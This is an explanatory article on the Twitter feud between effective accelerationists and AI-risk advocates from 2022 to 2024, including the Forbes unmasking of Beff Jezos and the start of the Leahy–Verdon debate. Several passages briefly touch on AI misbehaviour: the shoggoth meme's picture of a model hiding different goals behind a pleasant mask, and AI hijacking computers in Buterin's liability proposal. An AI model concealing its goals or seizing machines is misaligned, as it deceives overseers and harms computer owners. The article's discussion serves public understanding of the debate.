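# Doomers and accelerationists on Twitter, and the debate between Connor Leahy and Beff Jezos

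## How the quarrel began on Twitter, 2022 to mid-2023

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers. In 2023 and 2024, e/acc's supporters had a long and often ugly argument with AI-risk advocates on Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023. The advocates, whom opponents mostly called "doomers", believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that its development should be slowed or controlled. The best-known episode came in early 2024, when Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the account Beff Jezos,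 for three hours.

Verdon had worked on quantum computing before he turned to AI hardware, and he posted under the pseudonym until Forbes identified him in December 2023. His closest ally and co-founder went by bayeslord. On the other side, the person e/acc people mentioned most was Eliezer Yudkowsky. As Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. The blog he started a year later with the economist Robin Hanson was the forerunner of LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear thinking. Leahy, by contrast, had once done what e/acc wanted more of, as a co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. He then co-founded Conjecture, the safety company.

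Both camps appear to have overlapped with TPOT ("This Part Of Twitter"), a loose network of accounts that grew partly out of the rationalist community and whose users prefer play and irony to formal argument, though the evidence is only suggestive. When Verdon announced e/acc, he described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", which sounds like the same network. The pseudonyms, in-jokes and late-night audio chats also fit. But TPOT has no membership list, and the leading figures had other affiliations. Yudkowsky belonged to the rationalist community he had gathered, and the e/acc founders, by Verdon's account, worked in machine learning at big technology companies. The term "TPOT" describes the style of the quarrel, and probably much of its audience, better than it describes the two camps.

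### From late-night Spaces to a manifesto

Verdon told the origin story at length in February 2024 in a Twitter Space, a public live audio conversation. AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) is a machine transcript of it. In 2021 he was at Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects, doing work so secret that he could hardly discuss it with his colleagues. He felt isolated in the second year of the pandemic, and he began hosting Spaces at three in the morning to find people who thought as he did. bayeslord remembered audiences of five or ten, "maybe 20".

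Verdon and bayeslord described their motives in an earlier Space, from the first months of 2023. In its transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Verdon recalls that the group bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety people, and that the name was a way to "troll them a bit". He credits the name to a friend, Zesty. bayeslord's worry was more political. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, as recommending world government and a global panopticon, at a time when the crypto billionaire and EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried was gaining political influence. bayeslord said he was paraphrasing heavily. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* discusses what it would take to protect civilisation if some easily made technology could destroy it, but does not urge anyone to build the panopticon.

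The e/acc movement launched publicly in May 2022 with a first newsletter post and a tweet from Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis, several people replied to ask what e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher critical of both camps, called its promoters "absolutely bonkers". On 10 July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the doctrine more fully in a page or two of bullet points.

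bayeslord said that the founders were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so they published bare principles and let sympathisers fill in the rest. He said they had not planned to give critics less to attack, but "minimizing legibility helped minimize the attack surface area". The brevity also let people adopt the label without agreeing on much.

### The argument from thermodynamics

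The doctrine starts from physics. Free energy is energy available to do work, such as the energy in sunlight or sugar. Using it up produces entropy, which is roughly the disorder of energy that has spread out as heat. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by a steady outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and shed that energy well, which he calls dissipative adaptation.

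*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* then argues that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it by reproducing, so on this view evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence speeds up the process because it lets organisms find resources by spotting patterns. The paper treats companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that moves resources towards the useful ones. It concludes that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that use ever more energy.

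The founders also argue against central control. They cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness within it, and argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variance. They add that no regulator can see enough of an economy to steer it, and that the effects of a mistake or a corrupt official at the top spread to everyone below. Fisher's theorem is about heritable variation in populations that breed, so applying it to firms and laws is an analogy. The rest is e/acc's strongest case, a respectable argument about dispersed knowledge that is close to Friedrich Hayek's and doesn't depend on their claims about thermodynamics.

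The thermodynamics needs a closer look, because the founders offered it as more than a metaphor. Their text derives dissipative adaptation from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem answers to that name. Christopher Jarzynski's relation connects the work done on a system in many repeated runs to a difference in free energy, and it is exact. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result that holds only for small disturbances, as *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) points out. The slip is one of labelling and sinks nothing by itself. The result that matters is the one the chemist Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

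$$\frac{P(+s)}{P(-s)} = e^{s}$$

Here *s* is the entropy a process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant (the constant that links temperature to energy). *P*(+*s*) is the chance that the process produces that much entropy when it runs forwards, and *P*(−*s*) is the chance that it uses up the same amount when someone drives it in reverse. In *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, Crooks gives the example of a gas in a cylinder. An experimenter pushes the piston in and repeats this many times, then starts from the compressed gas and pulls the piston out at the same rate. If *s* is 10, producing that much entropy on the way in is about 22,000 times likelier than using it up on the way out. For everyday objects *s* is enormously larger, which is why nobody sees a broken egg reassemble.

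The theorem applies only to a system that is in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature, is driven by something outside it, and starts either in equilibrium or in a suitably symmetrical steady state. More important for e/acc, the ratio compares a process with its own reverse. The claim that "the universe favours life" compares one possible future with another, which the ratio does not do.

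In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), Perunov, Marsland and England tried to bridge the gap by applying the Crooks relation to each of two states that a driven system could end up in. Dissipation alone determines which state is more likely only when everything else is equal. In a simplified example, reaching state A produces 10 more units of entropy than reaching state B, which favours A by a factor of 22,000. But the formula also includes the chance that each state slips back to the starting point. If A is 22,000 times less likely than B to slip back, the two factors cancel and the outcomes are equally probable.

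In the full equation, "everything else" means how many microscopic arrangements count as each outcome, how high the barriers are on the way there, and how much the dissipation varies from one path to another. Perunov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that their expression could be useful at all. One is that calculating the reversal odds requires knowing every transition the system can make, and with that knowledge one could simulate the whole system instead. They get around part of this problem by looking only at likely paths, and they end up claiming a general tendency, which they illustrate with simple models.

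Even the tendency has exceptions. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, reports a referee's objection that a path which absorbs work is more likely than its reverse, but not necessarily more likely than quite different paths from the same start. He also cites a simulation of toy chemistry, by England and two co-authors, in which absorbed energy drove lasting change but the system ended in states that absorbed less work than before.

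The most thorough check of e/acc's use of the theory is a LessWrong essay, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, which accepts England's mathematics and applies it to particular cases. Sunlight that misses a tree still becomes heat when it warms the soil, so the tree hardly changes the total. Mercury takes in roughly as much solar energy as Earth but has no life. Nothing is known to drive the universe from outside, so the theory's assumptions fail for the universe as a whole, which is the case the manifesto most depends on. And if entropy were the measure of success, throwing a bacterial colony's food into a black hole would be more successful than letting the bacteria grow, however long they grew.

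What remains is worth having. The Crooks theorem ties irreversibility to entropy with great precision, and England's work offers a plausible way for driven matter to organise itself. Neither predicts that life will appear on a given planet, let alone that markets will produce superintelligence or that the result will be good. (Whether anyone should obey a law of nature even if it did point that way is a separate objection, which came up in the 2024 debate.)

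### What the founder believed, and what the label meant to others

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* states that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the line that most alarmed AI-risk advocates. The text identifies Beff Jezos as a post-humanist who thinks that consciousness must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. It calls attachment to the human form parochial and compares it to the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

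Opponents read the text as indifferent to human extinction. It never calls for people to die, and it treats consciousness as precious, arguing that intelligent but unconscious "zombie" machines would lose out to conscious ones. The Independent quotes a supporter, Pandey, who considers the replacement of biological humans evolution rather than "extinction". The opponents' reading is still fair, because a person with no special loyalty to biological humans has no special reason to object to their replacement, and the text offers no experiment or calculation to support its claim about zombies.

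Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles seem to have meant something milder. In that early 2023 Space, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said the trouble since the 1970s had been too little change, that slow growth had turned politics into a fight over who got what, and that society needed more technology and material progress. He asked if that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Verdon replied, though Andreessen had not mentioned leaving biology behind. A sympathetic post, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, treats the movement as a revival of the extropians, libertarian futurists who had discussed mind uploading and space settlement on mailing lists long before. Studio Dirt quoted a tweet that called e/acc "pronouns for tech people" and counted at least seven sub-labels within the movement.

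Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific writer on AI and a firm AI-risk advocate, wrote in December 2023 that, according to surveys, perhaps about 15% of people who accepted the e/acc label endorsed the founder's position. He described that position as contentment with a future in which all humans die, which is an opponent's description and goes beyond the manifesto. He gave no sample size or question wording, and the figure is hard to trace further back. If the surveys were Twitter polls, like the informal one that found e/acc supporters evenly split between left and right, the respondents were self-selected. The figure therefore supports little more than the claim that a minority held the position. Still, Mowshowitz was a critic with every reason to make the movement look extreme, and he used the figure to say that most of its members weren't.

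Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, argued in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that e/acc and effective altruism were so similar that they would lie about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across.

### The Space with Grimes

In March 2023 the musician Grimes, who has children with Elon Musk, joined Verdon and bayeslord in a Twitter Space to discuss what she called a "good natured joust". The transcript, diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, is the best record of how the quarrel looked to its participants before it hardened.

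Grimes called herself "pretty anti-doomer", and her complaint was about e/acc's tone. She said the founders' jokes had spread beyond the small group that understood them and were panicking people who lacked the context. Some of those people worked at non-profits or had political connections. She had recently begged a powerful lobbyist, alarmed by e/acc posts, not to push for top-down regulation. She thought the constant mockery of Yudkowsky was "kind of mean" and made people embarrassed to care about safety. At parties she met people who only wanted to understand what was going on inside the models, but felt they had to apologise at length before admitting it.

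Verdon still defended ridicule. He called AI-risk ideas a "mind virus" and claimed they had left people he knew of depressed or suicidal. He argued that laughing at an absurd, frightening prediction calms people down. He also thought Grimes had the balance of power backwards, since his side was a few anonymous former employees of big companies, while executives with control over the future of AI listened to Yudkowsky. He predicted that those executives would use well-meant safety campaigns for regulatory capture, getting rules written that shut out their competitors, and that nobody would resist without a counter-movement as infectious as the AI-risk movement. He therefore argued for memetic fitness, the capacity of an idea or joke to spread whether or not it is true. He believed that a subtle argument would not spread under Twitter's algorithm, so serious content had to be presented as a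 joke.

bayeslord saw the danger in that and drew a distinction. One can start from messages one believes and polish them until they spread, or one can search through all possible messages for the ones that spread best. "We have only done the former," he said. It's a fair distinction, and any campaigner who has written a slogan relies on it. Verdon's own descriptions blur it, though. In the Andreessen Space he said that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", and a year later he spoke of engineering a viral culture that would bring about the growth it foretold. Someone who picks an ideology for the behaviour it will produce is already some way towards the second method, however sincerely he also believes it.

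The distinction also doesn't resolve Grimes's concern, which was about what strangers heard. A sincere message can still sound like a threat to them when it has been worded more sharply for Twitter. She gave the example of a recent tweet that offered a choice between acceleration and Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Alarmed people had been forwarding it to her.

The speakers agreed more than their tweets suggest. bayeslord did not object to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and he praised Anthropic's attempts to understand how its models work internally. He opposed licences for buying powerful chips and talk of sabotaging chip factories. Verdon claimed to be "more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers" because, as an engineer, he wanted his machines to work.

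They did disagree about open release. A speaker identified as Amjad said that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of harm, and that little harm had followed. A model comparable to GPT-3 now ran on a laptop, and he thought excessive caution had delayed progress by three years. Nobody in the Space had a good answer when Grimes replied that a year had passed between the leak of her home address and someone turning up to kill her, so a few quiet days after a release prove very little.

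Near the end, bayeslord said he was still struggling to find the real points of tension. Grimes told him there weren't any, only problems of communication. She seems to have changed her mind by that November, when she played at a rave co-sponsored by Verdon's company, under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". According to The Independent, she said she "deeply disagree[d]" with the movement and had come to "enemy territory" to encourage discussion.

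### The other side's monsters

AI-risk advocates had memes too. The most successful was the shoggoth, a shapeless, many-eyed creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, which someone on Twitter had drawn holding up a small smiley-face mask. The creature stands for a language model after its first training on masses of text. The mask stands for the later training, in which people rate the model's answers and it learns to produce the kind they like. The joke is that you can't tell much about the underlying model from its pleasant manner.

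Verdon took this as an insult to humanity. He told Grimes that GPT had learned from human writing, so anyone who saw a monster in it saw a monster in people, and anyone who shared the picture had already given up on alignment. Grimes replied that the person who made the meme was "incredibly optimistic". Verdon also didn't address the point that matters to the other side, that a system can learn to imitate human writing without acquiring human goals. But he was right that the picture relied on dread for its effect. Like the slogan "accelerate or die", it leaves out caveats, and it spreads for much the same reasons.

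The written rhetoric could be harsher than the cartoons. In April 2022, a month before the e/acc announcement, Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong that humanity was very unlikely to survive and might at least try to die with dignity. In a conversation with Grimes, bayeslord paraphrased this as the message e/acc existed to oppose. Amjad predicted in the same conversation that Yudkowsky would go mainstream within a year or two. He did so about two weeks later, at the end of March 2023, when *Time* published his essay calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the largest models. The essay said that governments should be willing to enforce the halt by bombing a rogue data centre. This was useful to e/acc supporters, who had been accusing AI-risk advocates of wanting a world police force.

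The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". Verdon had told Grimes that companies like these would use the safety movement for their own ends. In the February 2024 Space he was still warning that AI safety would give a few central organisations a monopoly, and he joked that "big AI safety" was trying to sell everyone more AI safety.

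## The "decel" label and Forbes's identification of Beff Jezos, late 2023

In March 2023 Verdon described his side as a few anonymous former employees of big companies. By the autumn, prominent Silicon Valley investors had joined it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. The New Atlantis lists a co-founder of the software company Notion and the science investor Jim O'Neill as sympathisers too. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose writes in *The Automation Race* that he had dismissed e/acc as a fringe novelty until people like Andreessen began appearing in its Twitter Spaces. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied to a Beff Jezos tweet with the joke "you cannot out-accelerate me".

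On 16 October Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), about 5,000 words of short declarations, most of them beginning "We believe". It closes with a list of more than fifty "patron saints" whose work he recommends, including Adam Smith and John von Neumann. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before the letter A.

Andreessen's argument is more conventional than the founders' argument from physics. He argues that growth is the source of nearly everything good, that technology is the only unlimited source of growth, and that markets find good uses for technology better than any planner. As in his Space with the founders, he does not mention leaving biology behind. He calls the machinery of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", and he insists that people will always be its masters.

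The manifesto is harsher about opponents. Andreessen names "deceleration" as an enemy and blames sixty years of demoralisation on a list of slogans that includes "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also writes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

Delaying AI does have victims. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would end all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths, or about 0.75% of the people now alive. But if that year of caution lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives than were lost, even without counting future generations. The argument therefore depends on whether there is a risk of that size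 and whether delay would reduce it. Andreessen assumes that the answer is no, and he counts only the deaths from delay.

### The OpenAI crisis, as the camps saw it

A month later, on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, which gave the two camps a real event to fight over. In a statement reproduced in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), the board said it had dismissed him because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no details, and people on Twitter speculated about them.

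*Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected some of that weekend's posts. Andreessen wrote "E/acc!" and shared a thread in which Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company, told "doomer people" they had wasted their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt". Beff Jezos replied that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised his followers to make sure their own boards were friendly to e/acc and not to effective altruism. The investor David Sacks wanted Altman to return and the non-profit that controlled OpenAI to become an ordinary company.

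They had some grounds for this. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* points out that two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement. A third, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was helping to lead the company's research on controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI had also begun as a non-profit because its founders did not trust a for-profit company to build such AI.

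Still, the evidence for the theory was weak. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) set out to explain the "accel/decel" split at the heart of the affair, but acknowledged in its first paragraph that confidentiality agreements still hid the full truth. Altman was also an odd hero for accelerationists, since he had signed the statement on extinction risk that May. He was reinstated within five days. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it matches what the old board said at the time, and nobody has produced comparable evidence that effective altruists planned a takeover.

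The interpretation lasted anyway, and Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* shows how it worked in practice. The essay uses "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists" as names for one class of panicky people. It acknowledges that the groups do not fully overlap and that not every director belonged to one, but justifies the grouping by their shared relationships and philosophical roots.

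### What "decel" lumps together

E/acc supporters coined "decel", short for "decelerationist", as an insult. The term reached the general press during the OpenAI crisis. On 20 November 2023, TechCrunch described "tech folks" whom others called decels, citing Elon Musk and the other signatories of the pause letter as examples. It said decels still wanted to build new AI, but more carefully.

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), a post on the dictionary's blog that July, used the TechCrunch passage to illustrate the word. The two do not quite match. The blog defines a decel as someone who thinks that "AI and other new technologies" are moving dangerously fast and that people should deliberately slow progress down. The people in the example were worried about one technology, and Musk's companies were making rockets and electric cars. The definition also carries no warning that the word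 is usually hostile. (In Donald Trump's second term it got as far as a headline about the president, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.)

The question "are you an accelerationist or a decel?" combines several others. It covers how likely advanced AI is to kill people or take control from them, and how soon it could do so. It also covers whether slowing down would help or would just move the work to less careful developers, who would enforce a slowdown, and what else they might do with that power. Finally, it covers whether the person likes technology in general. The answers need not go together, and they often didn't among the people in this dispute.

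Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Verdon opposed the same regulations for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun called himself a techno-optimist partly because he thought superintelligence was a long way off, while Verdon wanted to hurry towards it. NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* presents the whole subject as "e/acc vs. decels", but Christine Parthemore, a former Pentagon official quoted in it, fits neither side. She told CNBC that AI in charge of nuclear weapons could cause "mass scale death", but also that "slowing down is not part of the solution set".

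Zvi Mowshowitz made the most forceful objection to the label in December 2023. He wrote that the people e/acc supporters called decels were among the most pro-technology people in the country. He and Yudkowsky strongly favoured nuclear power and almost everything else engineers might build, except machines smarter than people. He thought "decel" had come into use because "doomer" was no longer insulting enough. He also took asking whether someone was a decel as strong evidence that the questioner was an accelerationist, since anyone else would have asked a better question.

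His other, tactical argument was that people outside Silicon Valley would not choose between acceleration and deceleration the way e/acc expected, because they liked the technology industry much less than the "decels" did. The columnist Ezra Klein had made a similar argument in October, saying that contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Mowshowitz used insults too. He compared e/acc to Waluigi, the spiteful double of a Nintendo hero, and called its position stupid.

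The best defence of the word "decel" came from Noah Smith, an economics writer outside e/acc. In Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*, from October 2023, he concedes that most decels would not call themselves that, but he wants to judge them by where their attitudes lead. His main examples are the campaigns against mRNA vaccines, which had saved millions of lives, and against solar power, which had become very cheap. He thinks the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s may have been the most successful decel movement of modern times. In each case, opponents raised some reasonable doubts and then helped turn a useful invention into a political quarrel. Smith sees the fear of AI as another example of this pattern.

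Smith has a serious argument. People who oppose a technology nearly always believe that theirs is the special case, and stopping nuclear power did real harm, even though the harm was hard to see. Ignoring such people would have worked well for most of the last two centuries. But Smith's evidence concerns vaccines and solar panels, and he deals with extinction in half a sentence about "a few online 'rationalists'" who expect Skynet. A reader replied under the post that many computer scientists and engineers had signed the warning too. The rule also fails in the one case that AI-risk advocates care about, a technology whose first serious accident would leave nobody alive to learn from it. "Decel" accurately describes what signatories of the pause letter believe about the largest AI models, but it is usually wrong about their other beliefs.

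### Buterin's middle position

On 27 November 2023, ten days after Altman's dismissal, Vitalik Buterin published an essay offering an alternative to the two camps. Buterin created Ethereum, the blockchain with the second most valuable cryptocurrency, and few people could call him an enemy of technology. *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

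Buterin illustrated his view with three versions of an internet cartoon, which he described the following year to Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the accelerationist's version, a traveller has a bear coming up behind him and a single road ahead to a bright castle, so the only mistake is to slow down. In the pessimist's version, the road leads to a dark castle, and the good one is beside or behind the traveller. In Buterin's own version, the bear is there but the road forks, so standing still and running without looking are both fatal.

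In practice, d/acc means choosing which technologies to speed up. Its supporters would put money and talent into those that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. They would also prefer designs that do not depend on a trusted authority. Buterin thinks the two aims support each other because small, free communities can survive when defence is easy, whereas easy attack leads people to fight until someone strong enough to protect them takes over.

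For a few days, the essay seemed to have brought a truce. According to Wiblin, it may be the only thing that both Andreessen and the account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes have ever shared approvingly. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised it for combining ideas that people often thought were in tension. Buterin attributed this to having taken both sides' worst fears seriously. He put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction from AI at about 10%, and he was just as worried that a body powerful enough to prevent it would become a world dictatorship. Unchained quotes his complaint about "far too many plans to save the world" that hand extreme power to a small group, and applies it to both camps.

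Critics soon raised three objections to d/acc. Societies have usually fixed their technological mistakes afterwards, as they did with smog and acid rain, but the first mistake with superintelligence may leave no chance to correct it. AI may also favour attackers, because it is easier to train a system to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. And if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build the defences. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this last objection the most compelling he had received and responded with policy proposals. He would begin with legal liability for AI's users and for the companies that supply and develop it. Liability might also extend to the owners of any computers that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure those computers.

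If that were not enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One way would be to build large AI machines that stop working unless three international bodies all sign a fresh permission every week. Each signature would cover every machine, so nobody could use it to favour one company. Bayeslord had joined e/acc to prevent this sort of brake on AI. Buterin rejected the binary in general, but he was nearer to the AI-risk advocates on what should happen if the danger is close.

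### How Forbes identified Verdon

On 1 December, four days after Buterin's essay, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White that identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. According to the article, Forbes first matched details that Jezos had let slip about himself to public facts about Verdon. It then had Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, compare recordings of Jezos with talks that Verdon had given under his own name. Forbes reported that the speaker in one of the Jezos recordings was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon confirmed in an interview that he was Jezos. Forbes said that it was naming him in the public interest because Jezos's influence was growing.

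The figure is easy to misread, and the way Forbes phrased it doesn't help. A forensic voice comparison normally produces a likelihood ratio. The analyst asks how probable the similarities between two recordings would be if one person had made both, then how probable they would be if two different people had, and divides the first number by the second. The result measures how strongly the recordings support one explanation over the other. It isn't the odds that the explanation is true, because those also depend on how plausible it was before anyone listened:

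$$\text{odds after listening} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before listening}$$

Suppose the biographical details had left 10,001 equally plausible candidates, including Verdon. The odds on Verdon before the voice comparison would be 1 to 10,000. Multiplying them by the published figure of 2,954,870 gives odds of about 295 to 1 in his favour, or a probability of 99.7%. Those odds are very strong, but about ten thousand times lower than readers might infer from the published figure. If the analyst had known nothing about Jezos and had picked Verdon at random from the world's eight billion people, the same voice match would have left odds of about 2,700 to 1 *against* him.

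So matching details mattered at least as much as the laboratory's voice comparison. A likelihood ratio also depends on whom the analyst uses for comparison. A French-Canadian accent is more distinctive among Americans than among Montrealers, and an investigator who has already used the accent to narrow the field should not count it again as part of the voice match. Verdon's confirmation settled the question of his identity, but the order of the steps mattered in the argument that followed.

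### The argument over doxxing

Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, attacked the article the next day. In Pirate Wires (2023) he accused Baker-White of doxxing Verdon, or publishing his real name against his wishes, and said that Verdon had given his interview "under extreme emotional duress". Solana had seen emails in which Baker-White said that she and her editors had judged the story to be in the public interest, and he took this as proof that the whole technology desk had a policy of doxxing. Her colleague Alex Konrad, who had contributed to the article, defended it on Twitter. Neither had replied to Solana's request for comment by the time he published.

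Solana mainly argued that Verdon, a Canadian with an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers, was too unimportant to expose. That is hard to accept, because six weeks earlier one of the most powerful investors in the industry had named Beff Jezos as an inspiration, and Roose reports that officials in Washington were warning about the movement's growing influence. Solana was more persuasive when he asked what part anonymity plays in public debate, and whether its abuses justify abolishing it.

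Even people who thought that Verdon's ideas were dangerous condemned Forbes for identifying him. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, had taken his own blog offline in 2020 because The New York Times planned to print his surname. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* that he disagreed with Jezos but that "doxxing isn't acceptable". He blocked Baker-White on Twitter, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year, and said that he would never give one of its journalists an interview. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody should dox even a person whose policies seem likely to kill everyone, and that he had not seen anyone defend Forbes.

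Alexander compared the exposure with his own case. People had excused the Times because he had already revealed his name elsewhere. He argued that even they should agree Forbes had crossed a line, because it had caught Jezos by running voice recognition on his podcast appearances. By Forbes's account, though, what Jezos had said about himself led to Verdon before the voice analysis did. That makes the two cases more alike than Alexander thought. It doesn't make either exposure right, and someone who believes that pseudonyms deserve protection will want to protect careless people too.

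Forbes had a better case for identifying Beff Jezos than its critics allowed. He led a movement that campaigned against regulating AI, and Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the account, was raising money for a company that planned to sell AI hardware. Weak regulation and general enthusiasm for AI would both help that company, but readers couldn't take this into account without knowing who he was. Verdon had accused AI laboratories of using safety campaigns for commercial advantage, and it is fair to ask whether anyone's campaigning, including his, has a commercial motive.

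But Forbes could have reported that Jezos was the founder of an AI hardware start-up without naming him. Readers would have learned of the conflict of interest, and Verdon would have kept some protection from the strangers drawn to a famous and provocative account. That protection might not have lasted, since there were few such start-ups and his followers were capable of working out which was his. Still, the public interest in his business was much stronger than the public interest in his name, and Forbes treated the two as the same when it justified identifying him.

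### Extropic comes out of hiding

Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and again attributed the persona's intensity to Twitter's algorithm. On Twitter he announced "a new beginning for e/acc", in which he could use his scientific credentials to speak for the movement outside the platform. The day after the article, he posted a photograph of himself under his own name. He soon appeared on the technology podcast Upstream to tell his side of the story and say what came next.

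He also had a company to advertise. Extropic had been working in secret since 2022, and within days of the article it announced that it had raised $14.1 million. According to the newsletter writer Deana, Verdon had first funded it with profits from NFTs (digital collectibles), and its backers included Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur known for his efforts not to age. Verdon described the product as "the ultimate substrate for Generative AI in the physical world". Heat jostles the electrons in a circuit, which makes it slightly noisy. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress this noise, but Extropic wanted to use it as a source of the random samples that many AI methods need, so that those methods could run on far less power. This is a real engineering idea, and whether it works doesn't depend on e/acc's claims about the will of the universe.

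The exposure seems to have done the movement little harm. Roose thought e/acc had lost some mystique as a result, but none of its followers' enthusiasm. Soon afterwards, Studio Dirt put the account at 67,100 followers, well above Solana's figure, though one of the two may have been out of date. Verdon could now appear in public under his own name, and that same month he said he would debate Connor Leahy.

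## What Leahy and Verdon argued in their 2024 debate

Before agreeing to debate Leahy, Verdon had backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, according to Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then offered to debate him, but Verdon refused and accused Patel of wanting to push cryptocurrencies. He refused again when Patel suggested a live stream with no moderator, so that nobody could call it unfair. Mowshowitz is an opponent of Verdon's, and his account may leave out some of Verdon's reasons. When Verdon agreed to face Leahy, a prediction market put the chance of the debate happening at 83%.

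The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released the debate on 3 February 2024. MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) gives no recording date, but the two men must have recorded it in the two months before. The episode lasts three hours, and the argument takes up about two hours and 40 minutes of it. The moderator hardly stepped in. The hosts endorsed neither side and called both views "quite extreme" in the notes to behind-the-scenes footage, MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024).

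Little of the debate is about AI itself. In MLST's list of chapters, "AI discussion" lasts five minutes and existential risk nine, while institutions and regulation get 36. This was partly Leahy's choice. He said his main concern was "the stewardship of technology" rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and that 50 years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He wanted Verdon to accept some general principles before they argued about whether those principles applied to AI.

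### Leaded petrol, the false vacuum and the aliens

Leahy began by asking whether society should ban any technology. Answering yes is awkward for an accelerationist, who must then discuss which technologies to ban and who decides. Verdon avoided answering directly for a long time before agreeing that there might be some technologies society should ban.

They spent about eight minutes on leaded petrol, an example that partly supports both sides. From the 1920s, fuel companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and the exhaust damaged children's brains. The children had no say in which fuel drivers bought, so companies had little market incentive to correct the mistake, and governments eventually had to. The last country to sell the fuel for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. But people survived the error and learned from it, which is how e/acc supporters expect most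 technological errors to go.

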